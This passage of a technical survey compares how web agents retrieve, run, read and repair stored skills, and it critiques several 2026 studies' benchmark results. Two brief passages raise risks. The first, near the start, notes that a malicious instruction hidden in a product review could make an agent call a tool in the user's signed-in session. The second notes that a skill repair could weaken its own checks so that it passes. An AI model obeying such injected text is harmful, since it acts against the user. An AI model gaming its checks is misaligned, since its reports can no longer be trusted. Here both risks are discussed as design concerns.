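| Work for the owner | None | Building and documenting the API | Writing and updating the tools |

Web APIs are probably the fastest once the agent knows which request to send, because no page has to load. But finding the right request can take a while. The web API agent in *Beyond Browsing* averaged 7.8 steps per task, mostly spent reading documentation, fixing errors and checking its results. None of these experiments timed all three methods on the same tasks.

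Web APIs can also give an agent too much access. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) warns that an agent with a powerful key may bypass password prompts and two-factor checks that would stop it on the page. A browser function still faces the same prompts as the user. A WebMCP tool runs in the user's signed-in session, so a malicious instruction hidden in a product review could lead the agent to call it. The site can mark a tool as read-only or its output as untrusted, but Nabors notes that the way a tool pauses to ask the user isn't fully specified yet.

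It is less clear whether an agent needs the owner's permission to use a site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI browser that shops for its users. According to Nabors, Amazon won an order blocking the browser and then lost it on appeal in August 2026, because the appeal court treated the access as the user's own. The case continues, and if Amazon wins, browser functions could become risky to use on any site whose owner objects.

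Website owners have mixed incentives to cooperate with agents. Shopify supports WebMCP, and its customers are merchants who want to sell through any channel. A large retailer that also earns money from adverts may prefer shoppers to keep browsing its pages. If it publishes no tools and leaves wish lists out of its web API, an agent can manage them only by using the buttons on the page.

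## How does an agent find the right skill, and should it run it or read it?

A skill library helps only if the agent picks a suitable skill at the right moment. In a survey of agent skills, Zhou and colleagues split this choice into two stages. Retrieval narrows a large library to a few candidates, and selection decides which of them to use, if any.

Skill retrieval resembles document search in that the system compares a request with stored descriptions, but a skill also has to work in the current situation. For example, a skill that presses "Add to Wish List" matches the request "save these headphones" from the start but can't work until the product page is open. Mistakes also matter more than in document search, because running an unsuitable skill can change something on the site.

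### Choosing from a list

The simplest approach, used by SKILL.md folders, is to give the model only skill names and descriptions until it requests more. The computer-use agent in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) works the same way. With this approach, the model has to identify on its own when a skill applies.

*Skill-Use* measured how often eight models opened the relevant skill and found large differences. In the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.5 did so on 97% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 32%. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek's rate rose to 65%, so its low rate in Claude Code is partly due to the software around the model.

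Older models often picked the wrong skill from a large library. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose the right skill over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

Newer models choose skills far better, although they make more mistakes when skills are similar. *SkillCoach* (2026) scores each choice from 0 (no correct skill) to 1 (exactly the right ones). With 50 unrelated skills added to the library, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.87 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.84. When the added skills closely resembled the right ones, the averages fell to 0.71 and 0.59. With 50,000 added skills, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.46 and found no correct skill in 40% of cases.

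A website's library is likely to contain many similar skills, such as several kinds of search. A web agent can use the open page to narrow the choice, because most skills make sense on only a few pages.

### How WebXSkill builds its library

In *WebXSkill*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the open page to narrow the choice of skills. They also aim to fix what they call a grounding gap in earlier skills. A text workflow like AWM's describes the steps but can't execute them, so the agent may still click the wrong thing. Functions like those of ASI, SkillWeaver or WALT execute the steps, but the agent often can't see them. If a function stops halfway, the agent doesn't know which step was next.

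After a function call fails, an agent can still look at the page, and WALT starts a new agent to finish the job by ordinary browsing. But an agent that knows the intended steps should find it easier to continue from the step that failed.

WebXSkill therefore stores an explanation beside every action. This is a condensed and reworded version of one of its skills:

```
name:       search_products_from_homepage
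page:       the shop's home page
parameter:  query

1. Select the search box.
   click: input field with the id "search"
2. Type the search term, replacing any old text.
   type {query}: input field with the id "search"
3. Run the search.
   click: button labelled "Search"
```

The skills come from practice runs. A separate system, SynthAgent, explores each site, makes up tasks and records an agent's attempts at them. Wang, Wu and colleagues used 2,500 such tasks for WebArena. They kept the failed runs too, because an agent may complete several useful steps before it goes wrong.

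A language model reads each run and picks out sequences of three to six actions that other tasks could reuse. It replaces specific values with parameters and writes the explanations.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Software first rejects a new skill if its name is identical to that of an existing skill, or nearly identical to that of one on the same site. It then finds up to 20 existing skills with similar meanings and shows them to the model, which can add the new skill, replace an old one with it, or skip it. The instructions forbid adding a skill if an existing one has the same goal or if at least 70% of the steps overlap.

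Finally, the system runs each skill in a test environment and discards any that fail to run. This test seems looser than ASI's, which also uses a judge model to check whether the whole task succeeded. A skill that pressed the wrong button without causing an error might pass.

### From the page's address to a short list

WebXSkill groups the 591 skills in its finished WebArena library by the URL of the page where each skill starts. Asterisks replace the parts of the URL that vary, so `gitlab/*/*/-/issues/*` covers every issue page in every project on the code-hosting site.

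When the agent opens a page, the software looks for skills stored under the page's exact address, then under matching address patterns, starting with the most specific. It leaves out skills that need buttons or fields missing from the page and shows the agent up to 20 of the rest. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this a skill graph, but it works like a lookup table, because their definition contains only address patterns and the skills attached to them, with no links between patterns.

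The lookup takes little compute because no model has to read the page first. It should work less well on sites where the content changes but the address stays the same. The check for missing elements helps there, but requiring all of a skill's elements to be present at once would hide any skill that continues onto another page, such as one that searches for a product and then saves it.

The agent has two ways to use the skills it finds. In grounded mode, each skill is a callable action. The agent can read the steps beforehand, but software carries them out. If the call fails, the agent is instructed to continue with ordinary actions instead of retrying. In guided mode, the agent asks for a skill, receives the steps as text and performs them itself.

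In the paper's example of grounded mode, an agent had to publish a forum post. Its first call failed because of a formatting error, but the second opened the form, chose the forum, filled in the text and submitted it. The task took three steps, and the researchers would expect eight to ten without the skill.

In guided mode, an agent was changing the delivery address on an order. The skill covered the street, city and zip code but not the state menu. The agent noticed the state was still wrong, reopened the form and corrected it.

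### What WebXSkill's parts contribute

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the system on a cleaned subset of 154 WebArena tasks. GPT-5 completed 92 of them (59.7%) without skills, 107 (69.5%) when software ran the skills and 106 (68.8%) when the agent read them. Running and reading the skills therefore worked about equally well.

Some of the gain might come just from taking several actions per step, so the researchers also tested an agent without skills that could issue up to three ordinary actions at once. Based on its scores on the five sites, it completed about 97 tasks (63%), nine or ten fewer than the agent with skills.

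The gains on live websites were at least as large. On 11 of WebVoyager's 15 sites, the success rate rose from 71.9% without skills to 86.1% when software ran them and 82.7% when the agent read them. On Online-Mind2Web, running skills added 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on which model judged the results.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system, using GPT-5 with software running the skills:

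| Version | Success | Tasks out of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 69.5% | 107 |
| Skills found by matching page structure | 65.6% | 101 |
| No explanations of the steps | 60.4% | 93 |
| No skills | 59.7% | 92 |
| Skills found by searching the whole library | 59.1% | 91 |
| No test execution | 55.2% | 85 |

With all 591 skills in one flat library, the agent did no better than with no skills. Matching skills by page structure recovered most of the benefit, and grouping them by address let the agent complete six more tasks. A score near 60% on 154 tasks has a standard error of about four points, so the advantage of addresses over page structure is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that choosing skills by page, with either method, beats using the flat library.

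Skipping the test execution was worse than having no skills. The agent still used a skill in 74% of tasks, slightly more than with the complete system, so it evidently couldn't tell which skills were broken. On the shop, success fell to 40.9%, compared with 50.0% without skills.

Removing the explanations also eliminated nearly the whole gain, which supports the researchers' complaint about functions with hidden steps. But removing either the tests or the address lookup had about the same effect. The three parts clearly depend on each other, so it makes little sense to divide the ten-point gain among them.

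Because the practice tasks could have resembled the test tasks too closely, the researchers removed 196 practice runs that were similar to test tasks and rebuilt the library. The agent still completed 68.8% of the test tasks.

### Looking for a skill at every step

SkillAny, from Li and colleagues, also searches for skills again as the page changes. Unlike WebXSkill, SkillAny starts with an empty library and learns from each completed task, as ASI does. Some later work calls it SGDR, short for State-Grounded Dynamic Retrieval, the method's name in an earlier title of the paper.

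SkillAny cuts each successful run into overlapping pieces of two to five actions to get skills that fit the middle of a task. The four-action wish-list run contains three pieces of two actions, two of three and one of all four. The average run produced about 25 pieces, and the system rejected most of them. Each remaining skill has a program and a one-sentence description of what it does and where.

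At every step, a model summarises the page in one or two sentences, using the same kind of wording as the skill descriptions. The system then converts the texts to embeddings and scores each skill:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the task + 0.5 × similarity to the page

It keeps the 20 best. Many of these may be near copies, since they come from overlapping pieces of the same runs, so the system selects five with a second formula, called maximal marginal relevance:

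value = 0.7 × score − 0.3 × similarity to the closest skill already chosen

Suppose the system has already chosen one search skill. A second search skill scores 0.79, but its similarity to the first is 0.95, so its value is 0.27. A wish-list skill scores 0.70, but its similarity to the first skill is 0.30, so its value is 0.40 and the system chooses it next. The agent sees the five selected skills and can call one or use an ordinary action.

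With GPT-4.1, SkillAny completed 37.6% of the single-site WebArena tasks, 4.7 percentage points (about 36 tasks) more than ASI and 9.9 points more than AWM. It averaged 4.8 steps, slightly fewer than ASI. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it completed 24.2%, compared with 20.7% for ASI and 15.6% for AWM.

The strongest competing method was Contextual Experience Replay, which retrieves past experiences instead of programs and completed 33.9% of tasks with GPT-4.1. It beat SkillAny on the code-hosting site, by 37.2% to 34.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that tasks there depend on earlier steps, such as copying a project, and that a short piece of a run can leave those steps out.

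To see whether the timing of retrieval matters, they compared choosing skills once at the start with choosing them at every step:

| Site | Skills cut from | Chosen once | Chosen at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Whole runs | 30.8% | 31.6% |
| Shop | Short pieces | 27.4% | 34.6% |
| Forum | Whole runs | 34.3% | 34.9% |
| Forum | Short pieces | 32.5% | 35.9% |
| Maps | Whole runs | 30.3% | 31.4% |
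| Maps | Short pieces | 28.5% | 32.3% |

Short pieces of runs did worse than whole runs when the agent had to choose at the start, but better when it could choose during the task. This is probably because an agent can't easily tell that a skill for the fourth step will be useful before taking the first.

However, the last column also includes the rule against near copies, while the "chosen once" column doesn't. In a separate test without that rule, choosing short pieces at every step gave 31.1% on the shop, 31.4% on the forum (slightly worse than choosing once) and 30.8% on maps. Avoiding near copies therefore seems to matter about as much as the timing.

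The task was a better guide to the right skill than the page. The agent completed 28.4% of the shop tasks with the page summary alone, 30.3% with the task alone and 34.6% with both. WebXSkill looks up skills using only the page, but its agent then chooses from the short list with the task in mind, so it also uses both kinds of information.

SkillAny took 57% longer than ASI on the three sites in the table because of its extra model calls, averaging 9.4 per task compared with ASI's 5.4. WebXSkill's lookup avoids the repeated page summaries, but nobody has compared the two retrieval methods on the same web library.

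### Remembering what is already done

An agent that chooses skills by the task and the current page can still overlook what it has already done. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel booking that needs a passport number. A skill for looking up passports is useful until the agent has saved the number. After that, the skill still matches the task and perhaps the current screen, but using it again wastes time.

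On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, a suitable skill was among the top three results 38.5% of the time when the agent retrieved skills during the task, compared with 11.5% when it retrieved them at the start. Retrieving during the task raised task success by 2.9 and 5.6 percentage points on the two easier levels but lowered it by 2.1 points on the hardest.

Adding the full history to the search worsened the result from 38.5% to 34.6%. A short record of the goal, the operations already used and the failures so far reduced repeated work. For a web agent, that record could be just a note that the headphones are already on the wish list.

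Lin and colleagues also adapted WebXSkill and SGDR to tasks outside the web. On SkillsBench, WebXSkill completed 13.0% of the tasks and SGDR 11.1%, while the best method that chose its skills in advance completed 12.6%. These results are weak evidence about websites, where both systems can use page information that these tasks lack. But they suggest that choosing skills during a task is no advantage by itself.

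Recording how skills relate to each other may not help much either. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a graph that recorded which skills must come before others and which use another's output, but it did not improve retrieval. WebXSkill's lookup instead connects skills to pages.

### Should stronger models run skills and weaker ones read them?

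Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models should let software run a skill, while weaker models should read the steps and carry them out. Their reasoning is that a weaker model has more trouble recovering when a call goes wrong. They tested four models:

| Model | WebArena, run | WebArena, read | WebVoyager, run | WebVoyager, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% | 82.7% |
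| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.1% | 57.8% | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.7% | 53.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.2% | 49.4% | 71.9% | 84.9% |

A model's size doesn't predict whether it does better reading skills or running them. Qwen3.5-122B did better reading them, while Qwen3.6-35B, with less than a third as many parameters, did better running them. But the smaller model is newer and completed more WebArena tasks in both modes. The larger one also ran in a more heavily compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy. The claim fits all four models if "stronger" means better at web tasks.

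Weak models probably should read skills, while strong ones can do either, though the evidence is stronger for the weak models. On WebArena, each of the two weaker models completed eight more tasks when reading skills than when running them, and on WebVoyager, Qwen3.5-9B scored 13 points higher when reading. The two stronger models did better when running skills, but only by one or two tasks on WebArena, which is no real difference, and by three to four points on WebVoyager.

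As with ASI, running skills saved the agent some steps. GPT-5 averaged 9.3 steps when software ran the skills, 10.5 when the model read them and 10.4 without skills.

Letting the model decide each time whether to run or read a skill didn't work. GPT-5 chose to run skills 97% of the time and completed 66.2% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-122B chose to run them 96% of the time, although it did better reading them. It completed 42.2% of the tasks, less than the 45.5% it completed without any skills. A developer would do better to test both modes with each model and always use the one that works better.

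Agents don't always follow a skill they have read. Even when the models in *Skill-Use* opened the right skill, the best average for following its steps was about 64%. *SIGIL* (2026) turns written skills into programs that still call a model where a step needs judgement. Four models running these programs followed the procedure 100% of the time, compared with 26% to 54% when they read the same kind of instructions in a SKILL.md file.

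That reliability is valuable if the procedure is right. In WebXSkill's example, the agent fixed the customer's address only because it went beyond the written steps. A program would have left the wrong state on the order unless its author had accounted for the menu. But strict execution seems safer for a routine with a mandatory check, such as confirming a payment amount.

A system can also store some knowledge to read and some to run. *DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps written advice about how to approach a task separate from programs that operate the page. Each piece of advice describes a past mistake, how to avoid it and what to check. At each step, the system finds entries that fit the page, compares them with the task, and selects at most one piece of advice and one program. If nothing fits, the agent uses ordinary actions.

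For the wish list, the model might read advice to compare the full product name before saving anything, while a program runs the search. The model judges which product matches, and the program handles the predictable clicks.

DRIVE learned from 30% of WebArena's tasks, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested it on the rest. With GPT-4.1, it averaged 52.8% across the five sites, compared with 45.5% without skills. Programs from successful runs added 4.3 points by themselves, programs correcting failed runs added 3.0, and written advice added 2.3. No version had both kinds of program without the advice, so it is unclear how much the advice adds when an agent has both.

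## How can a single skill be checked and repaired?

Even a skill that an agent finds at the right moment can contain a mistake. WebXSkill discards a skill that fails its test run, while WALT has an agent revise a failing tool. ContractSkill, from Lu and colleagues, finds the step that failed in a faulty skill and edits only the part responsible.

### The wish list as a contract

A model first drafts a skill in ordinary text from the user's instruction and the opening page. It hasn't seen the later pages, so it has to guess their button names.

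ContractSkill converts the draft into a structured record, or contract:

s = (g, P, U, Q, R, T)

Here g is the goal and U is the ordered list of steps. P contains the preconditions, which must hold before the skill starts, and Q the postconditions, which should hold afterwards. R contains recovery rules for unexpected pages, and T contains the checks that decide when to stop.

Each step has four fields: a selector, an action, any arguments (such as text to type), and a post-assertion, which is the evidence that should appear on the page once the step has worked. A made-up contract for the wish list might look like this:

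```
skill_name:     save_headphones
goal:           Save "Sony Bluetooth headphones" to the wish list.
preconditions:  The shop is open and the shopper is signed in.

steps:
  1. selector:        the search box
     action:          type
     args:            "Sony Bluetooth headphones"
     post_assertion:  The box contains this text.
  2. selector:        button "Search"
     action:          click
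     args:            none
     post_assertion:  A results page opens.
  3. selector:        link containing "Sony Bluetooth headphones"
     action:          click
     args:            none
     post_assertion:  The page heading contains the product's name.
  4. selector:        button "Save to Wish List"
     action:          click
     args:            none
     post_assertion:  A message confirms that the item was added.

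postconditions: The wish-list page shows the product.
recovery:       If a pop-up covers the page, close it and try again.
terminate:      Stop when the postcondition holds or after 10 actions.
```

The format has no field for parameters, so this contract covers only these headphones. To save a different product, such as a kettle, the agent would need another contract, or somebody would have to replace the product's name in this one with a placeholder.

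The selectors identify an element by its role, visible text and stable attributes instead of its number. After every action, the software looks for the elements again on the latest page, waiting briefly for content that loads late. This avoids the out-of-date numbers that limit ASI's functions.

Other recent systems divide skills in similar ways. Zep, the system in *Learning by Doing* (2026), stores each skill as separate fields, including when not to use it and how to recover from known failures. Zep can check and edit one field at a time, and generates the SKILL.md file from the fields. *SkillTracer* represents a web skill as a graph of smaller plans, with transitions that software can verify.

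### From a failed step to an accepted patch

While a skill runs, a step verifier checks each action, and a final verifier decides whether the whole task succeeded. Both apply fixed rules to things like the page's address, its visible text and the values in its forms. If a step fails, the verifier returns the step's number, an error code and the relevant part of the trajectory. The code suggests what kind of edit to try:

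| Error code | What went wrong | Usual edit |
|---|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND | The selector matches no valid element | Replace or widen the selector |
| WRONG_STATE | The page doesn't meet a precondition | Add the missing precondition |
| ASSERT_FAIL | The action ran, but the expected evidence didn't appear | Add a postcondition |
| INPUT_INVALID | The page doesn't accept the value | Correct the argument |
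| LOOP_TIMEOUT | The agent repeats itself or runs out of steps | None specified |

A fifth kind of edit adds a recovery rule, such as closing a pop-up or reloading the page.

In the wish-list contract, suppose the first three steps work, but the product page has no button called "Save to Wish List". The verifier reports NOT_FOUND at step 4, along with the page's elements, which include a link called "Add to Wish List". The patch changes one line:

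```
- selector: button "Save to Wish List"
+ selector: link "Add to Wish List"
```

ContractSkill runs the edited skill and calculates its score:

J(s) = Succ(s) − λ · Cost(s) − γ · Edit(s, s₀)

Succ measures success, Cost measures effort such as the number of actions, and Edit measures how much the skill differs from the original s₀. The weights λ and γ set how much effort and editing lower the score. ContractSkill keeps a patch only if it raises the score.

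Suppose success adds 1 to a skill's score, each action subtracts 0.01, and each edit subtracts 0.02. The original skill tried four actions and failed, so it scores −0.04. The patched skill succeeds in four actions with one edit, so it scores 1 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.94, and ContractSkill keeps the patch. Editing all four steps would score only 0.88, even if the resulting skill also succeeded in four actions.

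This rule works poorly when a skill has two faults. If the search button also had the wrong name, the original skill would stop at step 2 and score −0.02. With that name corrected, the skill would reach step 4 before failing, but four actions and one edit would lower its score to −0.06, so the published rule would reject a correct patch. ContractSkill can combine up to about three edits in a round, but it can't detect the second fault until it has fixed the first. Giving partial credit for completed steps would help.

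The usual edit for ASSERT_FAIL, adding another condition, is also puzzling because it won't make the step pass if the shop saves the product without showing the expected message. The repaired step has to check for a different sign of success, which creates a risk of making the skill pass by weakening its checks. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) advises preserving justified acceptance criteria during a repair and revising them only with evidence.

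The paper's example of a repair doesn't fit the list of edits either. On a VisualWebArena task, a skill found a promising post about the moon and then stopped, and the repair added a click and an answer. None of the five edits adds a step, so the system that produced the results must have allowed edits that the paper doesn't list.

### What ContractSkill takes from program repair

Automated program repair has used this approach for years. It finds the fault, limits the possible edits and uses tests to choose among them. Lu and colleagues cite GenProg, among other systems, which repairs C programs. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that GenProg concentrates on code that runs during failing tests. It deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the program, and favours the versions that pass more tests. ContractSkill replaces much of this random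 search with error codes and takes its preference for small edits from later repair systems.

A program usually comes with tests it already passes, and rerunning them after a repair shows whether the repair broke anything. A newly written wish-list skill may have only its one failed run to check a repair against.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse: Optimizing Natural-Language Agent Skills through Program Repair*, give an example of what the passing tests can catch. (This Synapse is unrelated to the one that stored trajectories.) They repaired a text skill for answering questions about scanned documents. It told the agent to leave out units, so for a company with a turnover of "41,809.82 crores", the agent answered "41,809.82", omitting the word that multiplies the figure by ten million.

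The patch added an instruction to keep units printed as part of the value, which corrected answers that had left them out. But a previously correct answer about a receipt gained a comma and became wrong. Synapse detected this error because it also reran tests that relied on a neighbouring instruction. It recorded the error but still accepted the patch, because the new version passed more tests in a separate validation set.

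### When an unchecked skill is worse than none

Lu and colleagues tested ContractSkill on a subset of VisualWebArena with two models:

| Model | Method | Success | Steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | No skill | 12.5% | 12.6 | 52,700 |
| GLM-4.6V | Unrepaired skill | 9.4% | 2.0 | 5,600 |
| GLM-4.6V | Repaired skill | 28.1% | 3.6 | 46,450 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | No skill | 28.1% | 9.4 | 42,600 |
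| Qwen3.5-Plus | Unrepaired skill | 10.9% | 1.9 | 7,300 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Repaired skill | 37.5% | 8.5 | 40,100 |

With Qwen, an unrepaired skill reduced success by 17 percentage points, apparently because the agent stopped too early. It stopped after about two steps, while an agent without a skill kept exploring for nine to thirteen. Lu and colleagues explain that the agent with the skill committed to a wrong procedure and ended the task before it could discover the mistake.

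Results from MiniWoB's simpler pages fit this explanation. Two steps are often enough there, and unrepaired skills raised success from 61.5% to 66.5% with GLM and from 56.5% to 60.5% with Qwen.

The harm from a bad skill also depends on what the harness does after the skill fails. WALT and WebXSkill return to ordinary browsing, so a bad skill may waste only a few steps. Lu and colleagues didn't test an unrepaired skill with this fallback, so some of the benefit of repair may come from undoing damage that a simpler harness change would have prevented. It is therefore fairer to compare repaired skills with no skill than with unrepaired ones. Repaired skills scored 15.6 points higher than no skill with GLM and 9.4 points higher with Qwen.

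Even the repaired skills left most tasks unsolved. For comparison, *WebChallenger* (2026) lists VisualWebArena scores of 33.9% for an agent using the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 46.6% for one using Qwen3-VL-32B. People completed 88.7% of the tasks in the test by Koh and colleagues. The task sets differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

### Do small edits beat rewriting?

To find out which parts of ContractSkill matter, Lu and colleagues tested several versions on MiniWoB:

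| Version | Success, GLM | Success, Qwen | Tokens, GLM | Tokens, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired skill | 66.5% | 60.5% | 4,600 | 4,500 |
| Free rewriting after failure | 62.0% | 60.5% | 2,700 | 5,300 |
| Repair without locating the fault | 65.0% | 70.0% | 4,900 | 7,400 |
| Repair with unrestricted edits | 68.5% | 70.5% | 6,600 | 11,300 |
| Full ContractSkill | 77.5% | 81.0% | 5,160 | 7,900 |

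Free rewriting scored 15.5 points below ContractSkill with GLM and 20.5 points below it with Qwen. Locating the fault and restricting the edits both seem to matter. With Qwen, unrestricted editing also used about 43% more tokens than ContractSkill and solved fewer tasks.

But rewriting did suspiciously badly, so the baseline may not have been tested fairly. Given a failed skill and another attempt, a model should fix at least a few mistakes, yet rewriting didn't improve on the original skill with either model. With GLM, rewriting also used fewer tokens than writing a skill once, although writing a skill and then revising it should use more.

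The gains are also concentrated in a few kinds of task. The test had 20 task templates with ten versions of each, so solving all versions of a template instead of none adds five points. ContractSkill's clearest gains came on two login templates and one menu template. Every method failed on two other templates, which involved clicking a link and entering a password. Those tasks are simple enough that the test setup might be at fault.

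Other studies find smaller advantages for structured repair. In *RESKILL*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a system that tracks several possible causes of failure with "direct repair", in which a model reads the failed run and writes one patch. They tested both on simulated household tasks and a crafting game, using three small models. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task type, direct repair raised success by about 12 points, roughly three quarters of the full system's gain of about 16.

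Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, tested repairs to skills that rely on outdated software or addresses. When the model was told only that the skill was out of date, one round of repair succeeded 10% of the time. Identifying the exact assumption that had failed raised this to 78%. A plain description of the change gave 60% and three rounds of ordinary self-correction gave 80%, but neither result differed significantly from 78%. Specific information about a fault helps, but it doesn't have to be written as a contract.

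Li, Chen and colleagues found that replacing their structured repair method for text skills with restricted text editing lowered success by 1.6 to 3.2 points. This gap was much smaller than the one between ContractSkill and free rewriting. Restricted text editing was a stronger baseline than free rewriting because, like the structured method, it limited what could be changed.

The value of locating the fault may also depend on the model. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, compared coding agents given the output of six fault-finding methods with agents that searched for the fault themselves. Success was lower with the supplied output in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 4.45 points. Accurate locations reduced the tokens used for repair by up to 39.2%, but the fault-finding methods often used more tokens than they saved.

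Locating faults is easier for ContractSkill, since a web skill has only a few steps and the run shows where it stopped. The 11 to 12.5 points it gained from locating faults with GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-Plus are therefore plausible. A stronger model might find the failed step from the same log without help.

### How many tasks, and which ones?

The VisualWebArena percentages don't match the experiment the paper describes. Lu and colleagues report 100 tasks run three times, or 300 attempts, but 12.5% and 37.5% of 300 are 37.5 and 112.5, which aren't whole numbers of attempts.

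All six success rates fit a set of 64 tasks and no other number up to 100, whether the researchers ran the tasks once or three times. If 64 is right, GLM solved 8 tasks without a skill, 6 with an unrepaired skill and 18 with a repaired one, while Qwen solved 18, 7 and 24. Compared with having no skill, a repaired skill therefore added 10 tasks for GLM and 6 for Qwen, and Qwen's gain could easily be due to chance. The paper attributes Qwen's 37.5% success rate with a repaired skill to a "packaged final verified aggregation" without explaining what it combined.

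The MiniWoB numbers have a milder version of this problem. Every reported rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, as a single run of 200 episodes would give. Averaging three runs of 200 would usually produce some rates that end in thirds or sixths of a point.

ContractSkill may also have repaired its skills on the test tasks. The system runs each skill on a "repair set", but the paper never defines that set or describes separate test tasks for the main results. Each skill starts from one instruction, so the system probably repaired it on the same task that later counted towards the score.

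In that case, the comparison with no skill is unfair. ContractSkill could fail, learn from the verifier that it had failed and try again, while the agent without a skill had one attempt. An agent with a 12.5% chance on each independent attempt would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in three, which is higher than the repaired skills' success rate with GLM. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, so extra attempts would help less. A fair comparison would give the agent without a skill as many attempts as ContractSkill.

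Rerunning a repaired skill on its original task is also a weak test, because the conditions barely change. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that VisualWebArena's sites reset to exactly the same state, and that related tasks change only the values within the same interface. A patch could therefore depend on the position of one product in one list and still pass every time.

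Program repair has had this problem too. Smith and colleagues ran repair tools on 998 faulty student programs, each with two independent sets of tests, one for the tools to use and one to judge the results. The patches often passed the first set while breaking behaviour that only the second set covered, and making the patches smaller didn't reduce this. ContractSkill's penalty for large edits therefore gives little protection against patches that work only on the repair task.

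Li, Chen and colleagues used a better design for their text skills, with separate sets of tasks for finding repairs, deciding whether to accept them, and measuring final success. On the final set, repaired skills raised success by 4.3 to 14.7 points on document questions and 4.8 to 9.6 points on mathematics. So repairs can carry over to new tasks, at least in question answering. For the wish list, a researcher could repair the skill using headphones, test the repair on a kettle to decide whether to accept it, and report the skill's success on products not used in either stage.

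### Giving a repaired skill to another model

In a ContractSkill test, one model wrote and repaired skills, and a second model used them. On VisualWebArena, the second model succeeded on 80.4% of tasks with these skills, compared with 32.6% with its own unrepaired ones. On MiniWoB, the rates were 96.2% and 83.5%.

Lu and colleagues chose tasks that one or both models had already solved, so the sample was not fair. The models' own unrepaired skills scored 29% and 36% in the two directions, compared with 9% and 11% in the main experiment, so these tasks were much easier. The VisualWebArena rates are consistent with 37 and 15 successes out of 46.

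The comparison also changes two things at once, since the received skill comes from another model and has been repaired. A better comparison would test the second model with its own repaired skill and with no skill. On VisualWebArena, the second model did better with no skill than with an unrepaired one.

Lu and colleagues also report that the runs with received skills used no tokens. Taken literally, this means the second model didn't read the page or make any decisions, and software carried out the stored steps. The test would then show that a skill can run without the model that wrote it, which is useful and saves money. It would provide little evidence about whether another model can understand or adapt the skill.

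### What fixed checks can't judge

Fixed rules give the same result every time, an advantage over asking a model whether it succeeded. But they can check only what someone has written as a rule. For example, ContractSkill's standard check for a click is whether the page changed or a new one opened, so a click that opens the wrong product still passes.

The wish-list contract is stricter because it requires the page's heading to contain "Sony Bluetooth headphones". But a page headed "carrying case for Sony Bluetooth headphones" would still pass, and the case would then appear on the wish list under a name that also satisfies the final check.

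Some requests can't be checked with simple rules. VisualWebArena's polo-shirt task asks only for "something like what the man is wearing", so scoring it requires an image model. Koh and colleagues also use GPT-4-Turbo to judge whether some written answers have the right meaning. Lu and colleagues describe their verifier as entirely deterministic, so they must have excluded such tasks, scored them differently or used "deterministic" loosely. They acknowledge that visually ambiguous and fast-changing pages remain harder to verify.

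A skill can also pass its own checks but cause problems when used with other skills. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) use the term "skill technical debt" for defects that may not break any one skill but interfere with finding or combining skills later. For example, a repair might leave the agent on the wish-list page instead of the product page. The wish-list skill would still work, but a later skill that has to start from the product page would fail.

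Ordinary websites have no benchmark to supply the final check, so a person or a model has to write it. If the same model writes both the skill and the check, one misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, a model that interprets "save for later" as adding to the shopping cart could write a skill that adds the headphones to the cart and a check that confirms they are there.

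## How much should one stored skill cover?

The "granularity" of a stored skill can mean two things. One is how much behaviour the skill covers, such as a single search or every step from a product name to a saved item. The other is how much a system stores, tests, edits and retires as one unit.

Suppose the shop removes its wish lists. If searching and saving to a wish list are separate skills, somebody can delete the saving skill and keep the search skill. If one skill does both and the system can't edit individual steps, deleting that skill also removes a search routine that still works.

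A stored skill can be larger or smaller than the unit a system repairs or tests. A ContractSkill contract covers a whole task, but a repair can change a single selector. Each ASI function covers only a few steps, but ASI tests it by running the whole task. If that run uses two new functions and fails, ASI keeps neither, even if one of them was fine.

| Design | What one item is | How the agent uses it | What the system checks | What changes after a failure | What another agent can take over |
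|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow collection (AWM) | A goal with example steps | Reads it in the prompt | The run it came from, using a judge model | Nothing in the stored workflow | The text |
| Library of browser functions (SkillWeaver, WALT) | A program for one job on one site | Calls it | The program, on test inputs | The program or its description | The program, if the agent can run it |
| Store of web APIs | One operation on the site's server | Sends a request | The server checks each request | The agent's request; only the owner can change the operation | The documentation, usually with a new access key |
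| Single contracted skill (ContractSkill) | A procedure with conditions and checks | Software carries out its steps | Every step and the final result | One field, such as a selector or condition | The repaired contract |

Sharing one skill with another agent can require sharing others too. Some of SkillWeaver's functions call others, so an agent that receives a filtering function may also need the one that closes pop-ups. Functions are still much easier to share than recordings. Zheng and colleagues, who built SkillWeaver, report that one Mind2Web recording, with its screenshots and page code, takes up about 0.3 GB for an average of 7.3 actions.

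### Longer skills save more but fit fewer tasks

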